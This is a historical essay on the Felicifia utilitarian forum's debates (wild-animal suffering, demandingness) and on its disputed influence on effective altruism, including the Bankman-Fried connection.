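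Effects on wild animals make the calculation even harder. Tomasik had already worried in 2009 that vegetarianism might increase the number of wild animals. If their lives are mostly bad, eating less meat could cause more suffering than it prevents, and the meat that poor people buy could reduce suffering overall. Anyone who took both arguments seriously could be unsure whether the side effect of saving a life was good or bad.

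In the careers thread, Tomasik used the problem to steer WeAreNow towards existential risk, quoting a member called gaverick who thought SIAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were probably more cost-effective than development projects. Arepo told WeAreNow that he was "strongly biased against" both organisations because neither had shown that it was likely to achieve anything, whereas the best poverty charities gave a large and nearly guaranteed benefit. WeAreNow wondered whether sending aid to Buddhist and vegetarian countries would solve the problem.

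In *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?* (2 March 2010), spindoctor proposed a group to campaign for wild animals and argued that people already sympathised with them, citing a cameraman who rescued a penguin from a hole in the snow despite the BBC's rule against intervening in nature. Arepo agreed in principle but doubted that such a group would work, because human interventions in nature had a bad record and few people cared about spiders. He also suspected that wild animals' lives were bad on balance, in which case the most realistic solution might be to wipe out most non-human life once people could do without it. He found this "very emotionally unpalatable".

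Gee Joe, a vegan, wanted to deal with farm animals first, arguing that talk of helping wild animals would make activists look absurd, just as Peter Singer's stranger opinions gave people an excuse to ignore him on poverty. spindoctor replied that wild animals were far more numerous and that nothing guaranteed concern would ever extend to them. Future vegans might still believe that nature should be left alone, spindoctor argued, so someone had to start spreading the idea of helping wild animals right away, even though no one could act on it for decades.

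Arepo thought the idea was very unlikely to die out, because concern for wild animals follows directly from utilitarianism. Tomasik joined the thread on 23 April and sided with spindoctor. Most writers he had read on the subject thought people should not interfere with nature, and he found this opinion worryingly common among vegetarians. Östman had also noticed that some vegan utilitarians were slower to accept the problem than utilitarians who thought eating meat might be justified. These are only impressions, but they count against waiting for vegetarianism to spread concern for wild animals. Arepo was probably right about most utilitarians, but they were few, and other people would mostly decide what happened to nature.

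Whether wild animals' lives are bad on balance depends heavily on the smallest animals. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that small animals such as minnows and insects account for almost all the happiness and suffering in nature, and that most of their young die within days or weeks of birth. Arepo objected in spindoctor's thread that insects may feel nothing at all, and that the more feeling one attributes to them, the less likely one is to be right. He thought their possible suffering was worth considering but not worth "treating as a black hole for resources". He had resisted the case for SIAI in much the same way, because he did not accept that a huge number could make up for weak evidence.

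### Living by their principles

Early in 2011, a member called Pat wrote in the careers thread about probably giving up the piano, because it took time and didn't help anybody much. Pat was still playing in late 2012. LJM1979 had asked how members decided how much fun to allow themselves, arguing that anyone who does less than the maximum has drawn an arbitrary line. Pat replied that playing sometimes felt like "throwing sand in the eyes of starving children".

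The replies were frank and mostly kind. Hurford recommended thinking in terms of better and worse instead of right and wrong, and said that some very useful things, such as giving part of one's income to an effective charity, are not that hard. Arepo suggested renaming the demandingness objection the "ethicalness opportunity", arguing that only consequentialism recognises people who go far out of their way to help as unusually good. LJM1979 was not satisfied, and asked what makes the arbitrary lines drawn by meat eaters and serial killers wrong if utilitarians draw arbitrary lines too. Hurford replied that utilitarians could still call one line worse than another, and that calling both groups "evil" was unlikely to improve either.

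Hedonic Treader argued that charity can backfire in so many ways that spending a little on one's own happiness might be the best use of the money. This argument is convenient for the person making it, and it would justify large private spending only if the best charities were hardly better than nothing. But Hedonic Treader was candid about the gap between belief and behaviour, estimating in another thread that utilitarianism never drove more than a tenth of his or her daily actions.

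yboris told LJM1979 what happened when somebody tried to do much more. He had pledged at least half of his pre-tax income to charity for 2012, then saw that he could give more and began to agonise over every inessential purchase. It strained his relationships with his girlfriend, parents and friends. He had come to think that a looser standard would do more good, because nobody joins a cause that begins by handing them a list of 10,000 products never to buy again.

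## What participants later said about Felicifia's influence

Several members in these threads later helped build effective altruism. In 2022 Anthis and Carey disagreed publicly about how much credit Felicifia deserved.

### Anthis and Carey

In his memoir that May, Anthis wrote that effective altruism emerged between 2008 and 2012 from at least four overlapping communities, which he listed in order of founding. The first was the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, and the second was GiveWell and its later partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Felicifia was third. The fourth was the group around the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord that started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

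Carey (2022) accepted the list in *Comments on Jacy Reese Anthis' "Some early history of EA"*, written in July, but worried that readers would think Felicifia had mattered about as much as Oxford. He ranked it third or fourth. He wrote that most of the movement's main institutions in its first decade had come from Oxford, and after that from GiveWell. The LessWrong community had contributed many ideas and people, but its own organisations mostly served that community. Carey compared Felicifia's role to that of the EA Forum in 2022. He wrote that such a forum reaches people far from any effective altruist organisation and turns up some interesting ideas and recruits, but "it is not where most of the work gets done".

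He also thought Anthis had paid too little attention to the group blog. He suspected that more of the important ideas, and more of the big contributors, had started there than on the forum that replaced it.

Anthis replied that he agreed with "essentially all of this" and wished Carey had said so when he read the draft. Carey quoted his own comments on the draft, which suggested putting "my" in the title because about a third of the piece was autobiography. Anthis made some additions to the memoir. He said he had written most about Felicifia because he knew it first-hand and its history was less well known. He still thought the movement's origins were broader than most people believed.

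Carey and Anthis differed mainly in emphasis. Both thought Oxford had done more than Felicifia, and both thought something like effective altruism would probably have appeared without MacAskill and Ord. Carey estimated that the two men did perhaps 20% of the founding work, and Anthis guessed much less. Anthis also thought the movement would have appeared even if any other small group had been missing. If so, it would probably have appeared without Felicifia too.

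Anthis and Carey both had a personal interest in how this history was told. Anthis came to effective altruism through Felicifia and for a time called himself a co-founder of the movement, though he said he had not done so since 2019. Carey's comments were partly a rebuttal of that claim, which is easier to defend if the movement had many founders. Carey had co-founded the forum and wrote that he "would love to take credit", but he still ranked it low, which makes his ranking more believable than the same ranking from somebody at Oxford. His view of the group blog is less well grounded, because he came to it late and presented his view as a guess about what people would eventually find.

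### Prominent members and early ideas

Three claims about Felicifia are easily confused, though they need different evidence. Matching posts to people is enough to show that its members later became prominent. Showing that an idea appeared there early takes a dated post and a search for older ones elsewhere. Showing that the forum caused an idea to spread is much harder. It takes some trace of the idea passing from a thread to a person who used it, and some reason to think that this person would not have met it anyway.

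The evidence about members is good. Anthis names sixteen people who were active on Felicifia and stayed involved in effective altruism after 2012. They include MacAskill, Ord, Tomasik, Stafforini, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, and Peter Wildeford, who ran the forum under his earlier name, Peter Hurford. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* gives the same sixteen names and recommends Anthis's memoir as further reading, so it probably repeats his list and should not count as independent evidence.

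The list omits Michael Dickens, another effective altruist who posted on the forum, and Jason Gaverick Matheny, whom the EA Forum's wiki entry on Felicifia credits as a contributor. Matheny was the "gaverick" whom Tomasik quoted in the careers thread. The people listed range from prolific writers such as Tomasik to those who came mainly to discuss their own projects. Some of the sixteen might have done the same work without visiting the site.

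Jeff Kaufman's *When Did EA Start?* (2023) gives some support to Anthis on when the community formed. Kaufman, who was writing about the young movement by March 2012, thought that the forum's discussions "started to feel like an early EA community" during 2009, slightly before the first thirty people joined Giving What We Can in November of that year. But he was trying to date when the ideas began to bring people together. He traced the ideas themselves to older writing, including a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and GiveWell's first blog post in December 2006, so his account makes Felicifia more an early meeting place than a source of the ideas.

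### An outsider's reading of the posts

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) draws on 4,836 texts, 106 of them from Felicifia. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists published online but did not join in. Gleiberman did no interviews, expecting members to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

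The paper's account of Felicifia therefore rests mostly on old posts and not on the memories of Anthis and Carey, but the posts are not a neutral sample. Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, and argues that the movement's leaders presented it to the public as a campaign against poverty while its core members cared about AI and existential risk from the beginning. Posts chosen this way can show that somebody raised a subject early, but not what ordinary members talked about or how much the forum mattered compared with other places.

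According to Gleiberman, Ord informally launched Giving What We Can on Felicifia in 2007, two years before its formal launch. In a post that September called *An even more ambitious pledge*, Ord recalled that friends used to ask why he didn't give all his money to starving people if he believed what he said. They meant to show that his position was absurd, but he had come to find the suggestion more and more sensible. In another 2007 post, Carl Shulman set out an agenda that Gleiberman calls virtually identical to that of today's longtermists, who prioritize improving the distant future.

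Gleiberman doesn't distinguish between the two Felicifias, but both posts predate the forum, which opened in October 2008, so they must have appeared on the group blog. They are the best available support for Carey's suspicion that the blog produced more of the important ideas. Two posts are too few to confirm it, especially since much of the blog is lost.

Ord's post also makes the communities harder to rank. He was a graduate student at Oxford when he wrote it, and Giving What We Can became one of the main institutions that Carey credits to Oxford. An early step in Oxford's contribution therefore took place on Felicifia, and how the two compare depends partly on which gets credit for that step.

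Gleiberman's clearest example of Felicifia's influence is the name of 80,000 Hours. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd were preparing to launch the organisation as High Impact Careers, but at the last minute, after a discussion on Felicifia, they switched to 80,000 Hours, roughly the length of a working life. Gleiberman cites a post that Arepo wrote that year, so the evidence dates from the time, although it comes from one of the forum's founders. Other organisers also used the forum to find an audience. In June 2012 Anthis announced a network of student groups there, which was later called The High Impact Network.

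Earning to give is a more important but less clear case. Gleiberman traces the idea to Peter Unger's book *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) and says it is generally thought to have reached Felicifia through an essay Tomasik published on his website in 2006. Here Gleiberman relies on a participant, citing a 2012 piece by Kaufman. On this account, the idea came from outside Felicifia. Members may well have helped spread it, but MacAskill, who was promoting it by 2011, could have learned of it from Unger or directly from Tomasik.

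### Did Miller anticipate Karnofsky?

In a 2009 thread about choosing a charity, which Kaufman cites, a member called EmbraceUnity proposed judging causes by their "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity". About four years later, Karnofsky wrote about importance, tractability and neglectedness, which became effective altruists' usual criteria for comparing causes. Erich Grunewald pointed out the resemblance in a January 2023 comment on Kaufman's post. Stafforini, commenting as Pablo, replied that EmbraceUnity was Edward Miller, as an archived copy of Miller's website shows. Miller had also described the framework in a 2008 blog post.

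Going by the ordinary meaning of the words, the two sets of criteria are similar. Utility corresponds to importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), and attainability to tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Obscurity matches neglectedness less closely, because a cause is obscure if few people have heard of it and neglected if few people work on it or fund it. Wild-animal suffering was both in 2009, but a well-known disease can be neglected without being obscure if hardly anybody funds work on it.

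The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because anyone comparing causes is likely to ask how big a problem is, whether anything can be done about it, and whether somebody else is already doing it. Karnofsky's three terms also share no words with Miller's. The case for influence would be much stronger if Karnofsky had adopted Miller's term "obscurity".

Stafforini was 90% confident that neither Karnofsky nor Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed a later version of the framework, had come across the Felicifia discussion. He tentatively gave a 15% chance that Miller's idea had reached one of them informally, perhaps through Ord, who read Felicifia. Together, these estimates imply at most about a one in four chance that Miller's idea reached either man.

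These are one person's guesses, but Stafforini also said that he had been an avid reader of Felicifia and did not recall ever seeing Miller's comment, which is stronger evidence. An idea that made so little impression on the forum's own readers was unlikely to spread far beyond it. More probably, as Grunewald suggested, many key pieces of effective altruism fell into place in different locations at around the same time. Miller deserves credit for having the idea early, but the comment is poor evidence that Felicifia spread it. Subjects that members argued about for years, such as wild-animal suffering, were much more likely to reach other people.

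### Sam Bankman-Fried

According to the EA Forum's wiki entry, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, visited Felicifia regularly in the early 2010s and was introduced to the effective altruism community through it. He became one of the movement's largest donors before FTX collapsed in November 2022. A court later convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

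Bankman-Fried made a slightly weaker claim in the interview that the entry cites, which he gave to Wiblin for 80,000 Hours (2022) seven months before the collapse. He recalled that his parents had been interested in utilitarianism since before he was born. At college he began to worry about factory farming, went "from blog to blog" and ended up on Felicifia, probably in 2011. He called it "a pretty cool place" and said it started to introduce him to people who later joined the movement. But he described a lunch with MacAskill in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as his "first real formal introduction to EA" and as the turning point. He said neither of them could remember how MacAskill had come to email him.

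MacAskill was still unsure two years later. On the Making Sense podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024), he told Sam Harris that somebody had put him in touch with Bankman-Fried in 2012, but he couldn't remember who. He thought Bankman-Fried had been quite active on a forum for people interested in utilitarian philosophy, where members had discussed earning to give, and he seemed to connect this with their meeting. He didn't name the forum, but it was presumably Felicifia. It may well have led to the lunch, though it remains unknown who introduced them.

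Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that MacAskill and Todd had suggested earning to give to him, among other careers. The writer Michael Lewis dates MacAskill's approach to the autumn of 2012. Carey had explained the idea to Bankman-Fried on Felicifia that July, without knowing who he was, and was unaware of the exchange until another effective altruist pointed it out years later. Recollections can therefore understate the forum's role as well as exaggerate it, although Bankman-Fried did apply for jobs on Wall Street after meeting MacAskill and Todd.

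Bankman-Fried's membership is not evidence that Felicifia caused the fraud. Other people read the same arguments about expected value and became doctors, programmers and charity researchers. He had also grown up with utilitarianism, and in the decade between finding the forum and the collapse of FTX he worked at a trading firm and started two companies. MacAskill doubts that utilitarian calculation explains the crime at all. He points out that the companies kept such poor accounts that in June 2022 their leaders misjudged a debt by $8 billion, and he thinks the decisions were closer to thoughtlessness than to a deliberate gamble. MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried to consider earning to give, so he has a personal reason to prefer that explanation.
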